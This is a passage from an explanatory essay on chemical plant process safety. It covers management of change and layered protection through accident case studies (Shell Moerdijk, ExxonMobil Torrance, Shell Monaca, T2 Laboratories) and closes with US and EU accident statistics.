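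The Dutch Safety Board traced this belief back 37 years in its report, Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015). In 1977 Shell had heated ethylbenzene to 130 °C with the catalyst of that time and found no reaction. Several things then changed:

- **The reactor.** In the older plant, liquid filled the reactor. In the new one it trickled down over the pellets, so some pellets could stay dry if the flow was poor.
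- **The supplier.** In 1999 and 2000 Shell compared three catalysts. It tested them for normal production and without any ethylbenzene, then approved one as a "drop-in" that needed no changes to equipment or procedures.
- **The recipe.** In 2011 the supplier changed how it made the catalyst. The content of hexavalent chromium, a reactive form of the metal, rose from between 0.1 and 0.2 percent to as much as 5 percent.

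The new recipe still met the specification Shell had agreed with the supplier, so the supplier did not point out the change. The safety data sheet showed the new composition, but Shell did not notice. When Shell's staff screened the catalyst for risks in 2014, they assumed from experience that its properties had not changed and ordered no laboratory test.

The warming procedure had changed as well. The design heating rate was 30 °C an hour, but the work instructions omitted it, and the crew agreed on 50 °C. The actual rate was about 55 °C. Shell had also let the operators choose the nitrogen flow, which helped spread the liquid over the pellets. The flow that night was about 240 kilograms an hour, compared with 475 in the design. The Dutch Safety Board found that wetting the pellets properly would have taken 1,700 kilograms an hour, so even the design flow was far too low.

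*CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, draws on the Dutch report to describe what followed. Ethylbenzene reacted with the barium chromate in the catalyst, and in the dry patches no liquid carried the heat away. The hotter pellets then set off a second reaction, with copper oxide, which produced gas. In the last two minutes the pressure rose from about 7 bar to more than 93 bar. The operators had seen fluctuating readings and alarms all evening but expected them during a restart.

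Shell had an earlier warning in 2010, when a sister plant in Nanhai, China, was warming the same brand of catalyst and its reactors reached 685 °C. Operators there suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not examine the operators' explanation. The supplier did not change its recipe until 2011, so if the operators were right, the change worsened an existing danger rather than creating it.

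Shell's MOC policy required a review of such changes, and a company review in 2013 had given the site's MOC process a green score. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that a basic test would have revealed the reaction. But a review team orders a test only if it doubts the answer. According to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, a senior safety engineer at Shell later explained that the company's test programme had left out this reaction because everyone considered the liquid inert. One lesson she drew was that teams should let outsiders help review their experiments. That seems right, because outsiders are more likely to question what insiders take for granted. A rule requiring the basic test for every new version of a catalyst would be safer still, since it would not depend on anyone having doubts.

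### Torrance: an old exception reused

ExxonMobil's Torrance refinery had a written, approved document for the job that led to its 2015 explosion. The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) shows how such a document can become dangerous when people reuse it.

The trouble began with the expander, a turbine driven by exhaust gas from the regenerator in the refinery's FCC. Catalyst dust had built up on its blades. At 12:50 p.m. on 16 February 2015, the expander's vibration reached a limit and the control system put the unit into "safe park", a standby mode that stopped the oil feed and the air blower, closed the two slide valves and sent steam up the riser. Hydrocarbons remained in the distillation column beyond the reactor, and the dust collector on the exhaust side stayed on and kept producing sparks.

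Two barriers were supposed to keep the hydrocarbons away from those sparks. A layer of catalyst would collect on top of the closed slide valve under the reactor and plug it, and steam would keep the pressure in the reactor above that in the column, so that nothing flowed backwards. ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving safe park but none for running in it, so the crew had no limits for that mode and no rule for when to shut down completely. California's regulator later proposed a fine of $7,200 for this omission.

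After four failed restarts, managers wanted to open the expander and look inside. The refinery's usual rules for isolating equipment made this impossible in safe park. But when the expander had jammed in a similar way in 2012, engineers had written a "variance", an approved exception to those rules. Workers had used the variance to enter the expander without incident.

In 2012 the engineers had agreed that the job needed both the steam and the layer of catalyst. The variance they wrote required the slide valve to be closed, but did not require anyone to check for catalyst on top of it. It also set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour, a figure nobody had calculated. In 2015 one manager took the variance to five others separately for approval. They held no formal meeting on whether it still applied, and nobody compared the state of the unit with its state in 2012.

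On the morning of 18 February, steam was blowing out of a joint that workers had opened beside the expander. The steam could only have come through the slide valve, so the valve was leaking. A manager wrote in notes that morning, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" Work continued. To let workers reach the joint safely, operators cut the riser steam from about 20,000 pounds an hour to about 7,500, still almost four times the variance's minimum of 2,000. One operator had asked about that minimum, "Shouldn't it be a lot higher than that?" His supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

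Hydrocarbons now flowed back from the column, through the reactor and the worn valve, towards the dust collector. At 8:07 a.m. a supervisor's personal gas monitor sounded. At about 8:40 several more sounded, and the unit's staff began to evacuate. Operators raised the steam to 35,000 pounds an hour, but it was too late to prevent the dust collector from exploding at 8:48. Four contractors needed first aid for injuries from running away, and a large piece of debris landed close to tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

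The CSB compared the two occasions using the plant's own data:

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam up the riser | about 7,000 lb/h | about 7,500 lb/h |
| Pressure from catalyst on the closed valve | about 5 psi | about 0 |
| Pressure in the distillation column | about 4 psi | 9 to 10 psi |

Nothing went wrong in 2012, when the steam flow was slightly lower than in 2015. But the catalyst had formed a plug in 2012, and the CSB can't tell from the data whether the steam alone would have been enough. Managers in 2015 relied on the 2012 job as evidence that the steam alone would work, although it had only shown that the steam and the plug worked together.

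The crew could have detected the missing plug with an instrument that measured the pressure difference across the slide valve. Engineers had used it for this purpose in 2012, but managers did not monitor it in 2015. The arrangement of the pressure sensors also made it impossible to tell whether the reactor's pressure was above the column's. The CSB suggested measuring the difference between the two directly and shutting the unit down if it fell too low.

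Another safeguard worked only during normal operation. After a 2006 hazard study found that flammable vapour might reach the dust collector, ExxonMobil installed carbon monoxide detectors. Its staff expected hydrocarbons to burn partly in the hot regenerator and give off carbon monoxide. In safe park the regenerator was too cool for that, so the hydrocarbons passed the detectors without setting them off.

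ExxonMobil had one respectable reason for staying in safe park. It considered a full shutdown a non-routine operation with dangers of its own, and Amoco's figures on startups support this view. But managers never compared those dangers with the danger of relying on steam alone, and safe park also promised a faster return to production. One simple remedy, suggested by the rule's question about how long a change will last, is for a variance to expire when its job ends. Anyone who wanted to reuse it would then have to justify its conditions again. The CSB recommended that a team including a process engineer and an experienced operator review every variance before managers see it. The operator who doubted the steam flow would have been a good choice for such a team.

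### Changes that nobody proposes

MOC begins when someone fills in a form, so it can miss a change that happens slowly. Two such changes helped cause the Torrance explosion. ExxonMobil had predicted the slide valve's chance of failure for runs of four to five years between overhauls, but scheduled the next overhaul more than six years after the last. The pressure in the column had risen because a heat exchanger leaked light hydrocarbons into it. Workers should have cleaned and inspected that exchanger in September 2013, but a valve needed to isolate it would not close properly, so the refinery postponed the job until 2015. ExxonMobil reviewed neither delay as a change. Its hazard reviews had identified that each part could fail, but listed only financial consequences because they covered only normal operation.

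The CSB recommended a risk evaluation whenever safety-critical equipment runs past its inspection or maintenance date. A missed date is easier to notice than slow wear. The eCFR text also uses dates as triggers. It requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate, and to revalidate each hazard analysis at least every five years, whether or not anyone has proposed a change. Such checks will still miss an assumption that nobody has written down, or that everyone copies from one edition to the next.

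Informal working practices can go unreviewed in the same way. At U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania, crews sometimes used pressurised water to wash the inside of gas valves that would not close fully. They had done this for at least three years without a written procedure, according to the CSB's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026). On 11 August 2025 workers washed a cast-iron valve whose two gates were closed or nearly closed. Water filled the space between the gates, and its pressure burst the valve. About 19 pounds of gas escaped and exploded, killing two people and injuring 11.

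The CSB blames the lack of a procedure and of a hazard analysis, and the company's weak safety management overall. The history also shows that MOC can miss a change nobody proposes. The first crew to use pressurised water changed how the job was done, and a review then could have checked what pressure the valve was built for. After the method had worked a few times, it became the usual way to clean valves, and nobody had a reason to propose it as a change. A supervisor described as the site's "water washing expert" gave the instructions on the day. Managers can look for such habits by watching jobs and comparing them with the written procedures, and should treat a job with no procedure as a finding in itself.

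Staffing changes are harder to fit into the system, and the US rule's list of changes does not mention them. After the Texas City explosion, where one board operator had been running three units, the CSB asked OSHA to require reviews of organisational changes, but the rule still did not require them as of August 2026. California has required these reviews at its refineries since 2017.

A plant can hardly review every swapped shift, but it could treat a change of personnel as a replacement in kind if the new person meets the requirements of the job. Whether they do depends again on what the specification includes. At Moerdijk the panel operator and team leader were trained and experienced in normal production, but as Leveson notes, neither had ever restarted the unit after a catalyst change. Shell stated in its own safety report that experienced operators had to do the restarts. This crew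 would not have met a specification that required experience with that specific operation.

### Learning by small steps

Some useful changes don't need a review board. In 1957 the statistician George Box, who had worked for the British chemical company ICI, proposed that plants should routinely produce information as well as products. In his method, evolutionary operation, the ordinary crew makes small planned adjustments during normal production and repeats them until their average effect is clear. Unlike the moves in a step test, these adjustments are small enough to keep the product saleable, so the effect of each one can't be distinguished from noise without repetition.

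Take a reactor that runs at 150 °C and 10 bar. In each cycle the crew makes one run at those settings and one at each combination of 2 °C more or less and 0.2 bar more or less. Suppose that after several cycles the average yields are:

| | 9.8 bar | 10 bar | 10.2 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 °C | 81.0% | | 80.4% |
| 150 °C | | 81.3% | |
| 152 °C | 82.2% | | 81.2% |

The effect of the higher temperature is the average of its effects at the two pressures:

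*½ × [(82.2 − 81.0) + (81.2 − 80.4)] = +1.0 point*

The effect of the higher pressure is

*½ × [(80.4 − 81.0) + (81.2 − 82.2)] = −0.8 point*

The five settings average 81.22 percent, only 0.08 of a point less than the plant would get by staying at the middle setting. If the effects are real, the crew moves to 152 °C and 9.8 bar and starts a new set of cycles around that point.

Whether they are real depends on the noise. If repeated runs at identical settings vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, each effect has a standard error of *σ/√n* after *n* cycles. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of size *δ*, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the crew needs about

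*n = 7.8 × (σ/δ)²*

With *σ* equal to one point of yield and runs of eight hours, this gives:

| True effect | Cycles | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 10 | 3 days |
| 1 point | 8 | 40 | 13 days |
| 0.5 point | 32 | 160 | 53 days |
| 0.25 point | 126 | 630 | 210 days |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many cycles. The formula holds only if nothing else changes during the trial, which is doubtful over 210 days in a plant whose catalyst is ageing. Running all five settings in every cycle helps, because a slow drift then affects them about equally.

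The method works for results that appear in every run, such as yield, but provides little information about rare failures. If 40 runs pass without an accident, the true risk could still be as high as about 7 percent per run, with 95 percent confidence. A single success, like the 2012 job at Torrance, rules out almost no level of risk. A crew also can't reverse every effect. Lowering the temperature doesn't repair hydrogen attack, and undoing the last adjustment doesn't return an FCC to its hot state once that state is lost.

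Evolutionary operation can become a form of drift. Ten successful increases of 2 °C take the reactor from 150 to 170 °C, although nobody has proposed a 20 °C change. Engineers therefore need to set the operating limits in advance and keep them fixed as the target moves. A step that would cross a limit has to go through management of change.

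## What protects a plant when its model, limits and operators are all wrong?

Controllers, limits, alarms and change reviews all depend on somebody understanding part of the process. Engineers add further protection for when nobody does. They remove hazards where they can, install automatic shutdowns separate from normal control, fit devices that let out excess pressure, and keep people at a distance. None of these measures requires a full explanation of what has gone wrong, but engineers still have to assume how bad things could get when they plan each one.

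### Removing the hazard

Inherently safer design reduces the harm an accident could do, or makes the accident impossible. Designers can keep less of a dangerous substance on site, replace it with a safer one, run the process at milder temperatures and pressures, or simplify the equipment so that mistakes are harder to make. A vessel that holds one tonne of flammable liquid can't release more than that, even if its level gauge is wrong and the crew has misread the situation.

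Designers can't remove every hazard, because a process often depends on the same properties that make it dangerous. An FCC can't work without air, hot catalyst and oil vapour in connected vessels. Reducing one danger can increase another. For instance, a plant that stores less of a toxic ingredient needs more deliveries, and workers could spill some at each one.

### Automatic shutdown

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from the normal controls, that automatically shuts down a process. It might close a furnace's fuel valve when flow through the tubes falls below a threshold, whatever the cause. This works only if the sensor is in the right place, and the flow meter at Martinez was not.

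The international standard IEC 61511 grades each shutdown function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

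The level applies to the complete function, from sensor to valve, so a very reliable computer is little help if the valve sticks.

Many of these failures stay hidden. A shutdown valve can seize while it stands open, and nobody will notice until the crew tests it or needs it. If hidden failures occur at a steady low rate, then

*average chance of failing when needed ≈ ½ × hidden failures per year × years between tests*

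If the function has 0.02 hidden failures a year and the plant tests it every year, it fails 1 in 100 times when it is needed. If the plant tests the same equipment only every five years, it fails 1 in 20 times.

Shutdown systems also trip when they shouldn't, and every false trip means another risky restart. Many systems therefore use three sensors and trip only when at least two detect a dangerous condition, so one false reading can't stop the plant. If each sensor misses a dangerous condition 1 time in 20 and the sensors fail independently, at least two of the three miss it about 1 time in 140.

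### Relief and containment

A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. A rupture disk is a thin piece of metal that bursts at a chosen pressure and stays open. Neither needs electricity, software or a decision by an operator, and both respond to high pressure from any cause. But they protect a vessel only if its contents can reach them.

In 2001, Williams Olefins installed valves on a pair of reboilers (heat exchangers) at its plant in Geismar, Louisiana, so that the crew could isolate one while the other ran. In 2013, heat entered a reboiler that was offline and cut off from its relief device, according to Aerossurance's *CSB: 12 Years of Deficiencies Prior to Fatal Plant Explosion*. The liquid propane mixture trapped inside heated up and burst the shell. The explosion killed two workers, and another 167 reported injuries. EHS Today reports that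 the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found the company had not effectively reviewed the valve installation.

Material released by a relief device also has to go somewhere safe. During a 2018 startup at Kuraray America's plant in Pasadena, Texas, high pressure in a reactor triggered the emergency relief system, as intended. According to the CSB (2022), the system discharged flammable ethylene into an area where contractors were working, and the ethylene caught fire, injuring 23 people. The CSB also listed disabled interlocks and the presence of nonessential workers during startup as safety issues.

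Containment limits the damage once something has escaped or exploded. Low walls around a tank catch a spill, and strong control rooms and distance protect people from a blast. Managers can also clear an area before a dangerous operation, which takes little effort, but they have to recognise the danger first.

### Finding the scenarios

Engineers need a list of possible accidents before they can decide how much protection to install. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time. They combine guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", with quantities such as flow and temperature. For each combination, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist.

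For example, given "reverse flow" between a furnace and the equipment after it, the team asks whether flammable gas could flow back to the burners. Given "more temperature" in a reactor, they ask whether the cooling could fail and how the chemicals would behave if it did. The guide words only prompt the questions, so the team must already know the answers or order tests to find them.

### Multiplying the layers

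For each serious scenario, engineers can then estimate how often the accident would happen. Layer-of-protection analysis multiplies the frequency of the initiating fault by the probability that each independent protection layer fails. A layer is independent if neither the initiating fault nor the failure of any other safeguard would stop it from working.

Suppose that a fault which would overpressure a vessel occurs 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An operator who receives an alarm fails to stop it 1 time in 10, an automatic trip fails 1 time in 100, and a relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The expected rate is

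*0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.000001 accidents a year*

or one in a million years. These are illustrative round numbers, and real estimates are often good only to a factor of ten or so. The result also covers a single scenario. A plant with 500 such scenarios could expect one of these accidents about every 2,000 years.

Now let the alarm and the trip share a sensor that fails 1 time in 20. When it fails, the operator gets no warning and the trip doesn't act, so only the relief valve remains:

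*0.1 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.00005 accidents a year*

That is 5 in 100,000, fifty times as high as before. The true figure is slightly higher, because the operator and the trip can both fail even when the sensor works.

Part of the increase would occur even with separate sensors, since a sensor that fails 1 time in 20 makes any trip worse. To separate the two effects, suppose that the operator and the rest of the trip still fail 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100 for other reasons:

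| Arrangement | Chance that operator and trip both fail | Accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors never fail | 0.1% | 1 |
| Two separate sensors, each failing 1 time in 20 | 0.86% | 8.6 |
| One shared sensor, failing 1 time in 20 | 5.1% | 51 |

Poor sensors alone make accidents almost nine times as frequent, and sharing a sensor multiplies that frequency by another six. Better equipment elsewhere would hardly help. If the trip's logic and valve failed only 1 time in 1,000, the last figure would fall from 51 to 50.

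The multiplication depends on independence because the chance that two safeguards both fail is really

*chance that the alarm response fails × chance that the trip fails, given that the alarm response has failed*

Engineers usually know only how often the trip fails overall, not how often it fails when the alarm has already failed. They can use the overall rate in place of the second if an alarm failure makes a trip failure no more likely. But when the alarm and the trip share a sensor, some faults in that sensor disable both.

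Independence also lets engineers support a very low estimate of accident frequency by testing each layer separately. Nobody can watch a vessel for a million years, but about 300 successful tests in a row can show, with 95 percent confidence, that a trip fails less than 1 time in 100. These tests can't show that the layers fail independently, so engineers also have to look for shared sensors, valves, power supplies and maintenance crews. One technician can miscalibrate two instruments on the same afternoon. Engineers also have to check whether the fault that starts an accident could disable a layer. If a stuck level gauge made the controller overfill a tank, an alarm that uses the same gauge adds no protection. AI safeguards can share weaknesses too, for example when one model monitors another that had similar training.

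### Eleven controls at Monaca

Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, opened in 2022 and turns ethane into ethylene in seven furnaces. The process also produces coke, which collects in large vertical pipes called coke traps. In spring 2025 Shell decided to clean the traps on all seven furnaces for the first time, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026).

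Workers closed two motor-operated valves to clean the trap on Furnace 5. The valves were in series on the line between the furnace and a quench tower, which received flammable cracked gas from the other furnaces. The workers finished cleaning on 3 June and began returning the furnace to service on 4 June, with its pilot flames lit and four other furnaces making gas. A process control engineer who had never done the task had to open the valve nearer the tower while the valve nearer the furnace stayed shut.

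Most of this account of what happened next comes from *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a summary of the CSB's report on the blog Bureaucracy Times. The engineer was working on the safety system's logic screen, which showed three valves with tags ending in 511, 512 and 513. The furnace-side valve was near the top of the screen and the tower-side valve near the bottom. When the engineer switched to debug mode, the screen refreshed and jumped back to the top, and the engineer opened the furnace-side valve by mistake.

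An alarm sounded when that valve moved. The alarm's description was almost the same as the one for the intended valve, and the operators were expecting a valve to open, so they acknowledged it and did nothing more. The intended valve later opened too. Gas flowed back from the tower into the furnace and reached the pilots about six minutes after the mistaken command (gHale, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*, 2026). By then, an estimated 641 pounds of gas had built up (Occupational Health & Safety, *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards*, 2026).

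The explosion, at about 2:20 p.m., burst a furnace wall and caused an estimated $95 million in damage. Fifteen people evacuated, and rescuers had to free a contractor from a lift beside the furnace. Nobody was hurt, but that was partly luck. Shell had set no exclusion zone because it did not regard the job as a startup or an abnormal situation.

Shell's hazard analyses had identified backflow of cracked gas as a potentially fatal explosion risk, and the company relied on 11 controls to prevent it. All 11 were administrative controls, which work only if people know and follow a rule or procedure. None was an engineered control built into equipment or logic. *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell's ethane cracker* (Frazier, 2026) quotes the CSB's finding that employees "had not been adequately trained" and were unaware of the company's safety protocols for the operation.

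The earlier calculation shows why 11 such controls give much less protection than they seem to. If they were independent and each failed 1 time in 10, all 11 would fail together once in 100 billion attempts. Even if each failed half the time, they would all fail together only about once in 2,000 attempts. Shell had isolated furnaces and returned them to service in much the same way 19 times before, and the explosion came on the 20th. The controls depended on the same small group of people understanding the same job. One accident can't establish a rate, but this one strongly suggests that the controls were not independent.

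The risk analysis had listed two of these controls as safeguards against an explosion: a response to a high-methane alarm and a startup procedure. According to Bureaucracy Times, the alarm was suppressed on the day and the crew was using a different procedure. The hazard-analysis team had considered engineered controls but judged their cost "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction". That judgement looks weak, because an interlock that removed even a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $95 million loss would save an average of $95,000 each time the crew did the job, without counting any risk to people.

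Engineered protection was also available. gHale reports that Selas Linde North America, which licensed the furnace technology, had supplied controls against backflow through a local panel near the furnace. Shell had not set up the panel for reopening the line after both valves had been closed. Bureaucracy Times describes two protections in the original design. One was a set of keys that workers had to use in a fixed order, which would have made it hard to open the wrong valve. The other closed the furnace-side valve automatically when instruments detected signs of backflow. As with the carbon monoxide detectors at Torrance, the protection did not cover an unusual mode of operation.

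The confusing screen also contributed. gHale lists unclear labels and the lack of a confirmation step among its faults. Clearer labels would probably have prevented this mistake, but a tired engineer can still confirm the wrong command. An interlock that prevents both valves from being open together protects against a wrong instruction from a supervisor, and even against mistakes nobody has thought of, because its designers only need to know in advance that the combination is dangerous.

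People can bypass interlocks. At Monaca the engineer had to override the safety system to move the valves at all, so it did not prevent the mistake. After the explosion, Shell let operators move the valves from the local panel and added logic that keeps the tower-side valve shut if the furnace-side valve is open by mistake. If this works well, operators no longer need an override to do the routine job.

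The CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) recommends more broadly that Shell search the unit's hazard analysis for every scenario that relies only on administrative controls. Where such a scenario could kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial damage, Shell should add an engineered control or an inherently safer design. After the fatal fire at the Toledo refinery, the CSB had similarly recommended protection against overfilling that did not depend solely on people. By December 2024 the refinery had added this protection in the two units most closely involved, and the CSB kept the recommendation open until the refinery dealt with its other vessels.

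### An unrecognised reaction at T2

The hazard at Monaca was on Shell's list. Critics of layered protection worry more about hazards that no team has imagined, because engineers choose the number and size of the layers to suit the listed scenarios. The explosion at T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, is a good test of this objection. The CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes the explosion in detail.

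T2 made a gasoline additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. In the first of three steps, molten sodium reacted with a hydrocarbon in a solvent called diglyme, giving off heat and hydrogen. The operator heated the mixture to start the reaction, turned off the heat at about 300 °F and began cooling at about 360 °F by letting water boil in a jacket around the reactor.

On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 p.m. the operator had a colleague call the two owners to report a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the energy of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, of whom 28 worked at neighbouring businesses.

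CSB investigators concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, but they could not tell which part had failed. A single fault could have been enough, such as a water valve that stayed shut or scale blocking a pipe. T2 had no backup cooling supply the operator could use immediately. It didn't do preventive maintenance on the cooling system, and its current procedures, unlike earlier ones, gave no instructions for a loss of cooling.

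When the CSB tested the recipe in a sealed cell, the intended reaction began to give off heat at about 350 °F. Above 390 °F the sodium also reacted with the solvent, much more violently, and the pressure rose at about 32,000 pounds per square inch (psi) a minute. At that rate, the pressure would climb from 400 psi, where T2's rupture disk was supposed to burst, to the reactor's rated limit of 600 psi in less than half a second.

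The owners were probably unaware of the reaction with the solvent. One of them, a chemist, had run about 110 trial batches in a one-litre glass reactor and reported that the temperature never exceeded 380 °F, ten degrees below the danger point. The small reactor also needed no cooling. If the two reactors had the same shape, the large one had only about a twenty-first as much wall area per litre of mixture to lose heat through.

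The relief system did not protect the reactor. The other owner, a chemical engineer, had sized the four-inch disk for the hydrogen expected in normal operation, and the CSB found no evidence that T2 had considered a runaway reaction. The CSB judged that a relief device set at 400 psi, whatever its size, would probably not have saved the reactor once the sodium began reacting with the solvent.

This supports the objection. An engineer who assumed the usual 1 in 100 chance of the relief system failing would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred, because in this scenario it was almost certain to fail. More reliable disks of the same design would have failed too, and two identical disks would have failed together.

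But T2 could have prevented the explosion without knowing about the solvent reaction, by setting the disk to handle a runaway of the reaction it did know about. According to the CSB, the same disk set at 75 psi would likely have opened during the intended reaction. Some of the hydrocarbon and solvent would have boiled off, taking heat with them, and the mixture would likely never have reached 390 °F.

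Three of T2's first ten full-scale batches had heated up unexpectedly, one of them out of control, which gave the company ample reason to investigate. T2 changed the recipe each time instead of repeating it to find the cause, and in 2005 it made the batches a third larger without any recorded analysis. A design consultant had advised a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), but the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found no evidence that T2 ever did one. The CSB thought a thorough study would probably have identified the need to test the reaction and the limits of the cooling and relief systems.

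Engineers can thus protect against some unknown hazards by acting early, while the process is still in conditions they have tested. They could have set a trip below 380 °F, the top of T2's laboratory range, without knowing what happened at 390 °F. To be effective, the trip would have had to do something like open a vent or start an emergency water supply, because turning off the heating doesn't stop a reaction that makes its own heat.

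Relieving pressure early has drawbacks. T2 ran the first step at about 50 psi, so a disk set at 75 psi might sometimes have burst unnecessarily and released flammable vapour, which would have to be vented somewhere safe. The two later steps used the same reactor, so they would also have had to stay below 75 psi. Otherwise T2 would have needed a separate vessel or a different relief arrangement for the first step.

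An early trip also can't help much if the dangerous reaction begins in conditions that everyone considers normal, as it did at Moerdijk. The distance between people and the reactor may then be the only layer of protection left. At T2, the control room was 50 feet from the reactor, and two of the four people who died were inside it.

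## Do these practices reduce accidents?

Reported accidents and releases have fallen at US and European plants, but it isn't possible to tell from the available counts how much any single practice contributed. The evidence for operating limits, alarm rationalisation and management of change comes mostly from accident reports, which cover only plants where something went wrong.

### The US accident count

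The EPA's Risk Management Program covers about 12,000 sites that hold large quantities of listed chemicals, including refineries, waterworks and refrigerated warehouses. An accident counts if it causes death, injury or significant damage on site, or known harm, evacuation or sheltering off site. EPA (2026) counted 147 such accidents at 12,396 sites in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 sites in 2023. The rate fell 41 percent, from 11.9 to 7.0 accidents per thousand sites, so closures alone can't explain the decline unless the closed sites were unusually dangerous.

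The EPA cites this decline as a reason to repeal safety measures it adopted in 2024. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposes the repeal, went back to a later copy of the same database and found more incidents in every year:

| Year | EPA count | Earthjustice count |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 147 | 204 |
| 2015 | 149 | 204 |
| 2016 | 129 | 158 |
| 2017 | 111 | 152 |
| 2018 | 105 | 152 |
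| 2019 | 119 | 160 |
| 2020 | 85 | 110 |
| 2021 | 86 | 120 |
| 2022 | 83 | 120 |
| 2023 | 81 | 123 |

Some of the gap comes from late reporting, because sites update their filings on a five-year cycle. Earthjustice's count also seems to include releases with no reported harm. These made up 31 percent of the incidents it found for 2011 to 2020, and the gap between the two counts is 27 percent, so the difference in definition may explain most of the gap. In any case, the larger count also falls, by 40 percent over the ten years.

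Earthjustice argues that the number of incidents a year has barely changed, but its evidence is weak. It finds an average of 182 a year both for 2004 to 2025 and for 2011 to 2020. The midpoints of those periods are only a year apart, so a steady decline would also give almost the same two averages.

Both counts dropped sharply in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted production, and have hardly fallen since, so the EPA's description of a steady decline isn't quite right either. In a separate set of reports, which companies send to the CSB, a campaign group counted 83 accidents for 2021 and 131 for 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*. Companies have had to file these reports only since 2020, so part of the rise may reflect better reporting.

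The EPA credits the decline to the prevention programmes that sites already had. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that the figures predate the main 2024 measures. The figures show that accidents fell without those measures, but they don't show whether the measures would have prevented some of the 335 accidents that still had effects off site. They also don't show that the older programmes caused the fall, because the basic rules applied throughout the decade and the figures include no earlier period or exempt group for comparison. Earthjustice adds that the EPA did not adjust for production or operating hours.

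### Release rates at refineries

Refineries have a more detailed record. After Texas City, the CSB asked for common measures of process safety, and the industry responded in 2010 with the standard RP 754. API (2026) announced the standard's fourth edition in August. It sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious releases, such as those that injure people or cause major damage, and Tier 2 covers lesser ones. Tiers 3 and 4 cover warning signs, such as demands on a shutdown system, which companies track mainly for their own use.

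API publishes the number of events per 200,000 hours worked at US refineries:

| Year | Refineries reporting | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 78 | 106 | 0.075 | 0.223 |
| 2015 | 95 | 147 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| 2020 | 101 | 85 | 0.061 | 0.131 |
| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.057 | 0.136 |

API prefers five-year averages because single years are noisy. For example, Tier 1 events fell from 90 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, a change that chance alone could easily produce. API calculates that the average Tier 1 rate has fallen 33 percent since 2012, but its 2012 average covers only two years, including 2011, which had the highest rate on record. The average has fallen 26 percent since 2015, the first year with a full five-year average, and all of that decline came before 2021. AFPM's *Health & Safety* claims that Tier 1 rates halved in a decade across refining and petrochemicals.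 API's refinery figures don't show a halving over the latest decade.

Companies report these events themselves, and the mix of refineries changed as more joined. The rate also depends on hours worked, so a refinery that automates jobs can get a worse rate without more releases. The public table counts a small fire the same as a disaster, although the CSB notes that the 2021 edition of the standard required companies to score each event's severity.

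Even so, these figures are a better guide to process safety than the injury rates managers used to rely on, which mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Managing Process Safety* (2025) finds that in many disasters managers had failed to distinguish process safety from personal safety.

### The European database

EU governments report major accidents to a shared database called eMARS. An accident qualifies if, for instance, it kills someone, puts six workers in hospital for at least a day, or does €2 million of damage on site. The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) counts 421 major accidents from 2000 to 2014, or 28 a year. It found little change over time, although the rules came to cover more sites. Wood's slides on the database give an average of 33 a year for 2014 to 2018.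 The average for 2019 to 2022 was under 22, according to EU Reporter.

A fall of a third is too large to be chance, but part of it has other explanations. Britain left the EU during the last period, which removed about 8 percent of the sites, and the pandemic cut production. The European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports that the number of sites in the remaining 27 countries rose slightly, to 11,059 in 2022. On that count, the EU has about two major accidents per thousand sites a year. The US figure of seven isn't comparable, because the EPA's threshold for harm is lower.

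### Comparing plants with and without a practice

A convincing test would compare similar plants that differ in one practice, or the same plants before and after they adopted it, with other plants as a control. OSHA's 1992 rule made this difficult because it applied to every covered plant in the country. In *A twenty-year review of the effectiveness of OSHA's Process Safety Management Standard*, Hoyle (2012), a Chemical Safety Board investigator, asked whether the rule had reduced major accidents. Hoyle drew on the board's own investigations, which were of plants that had had accidents.

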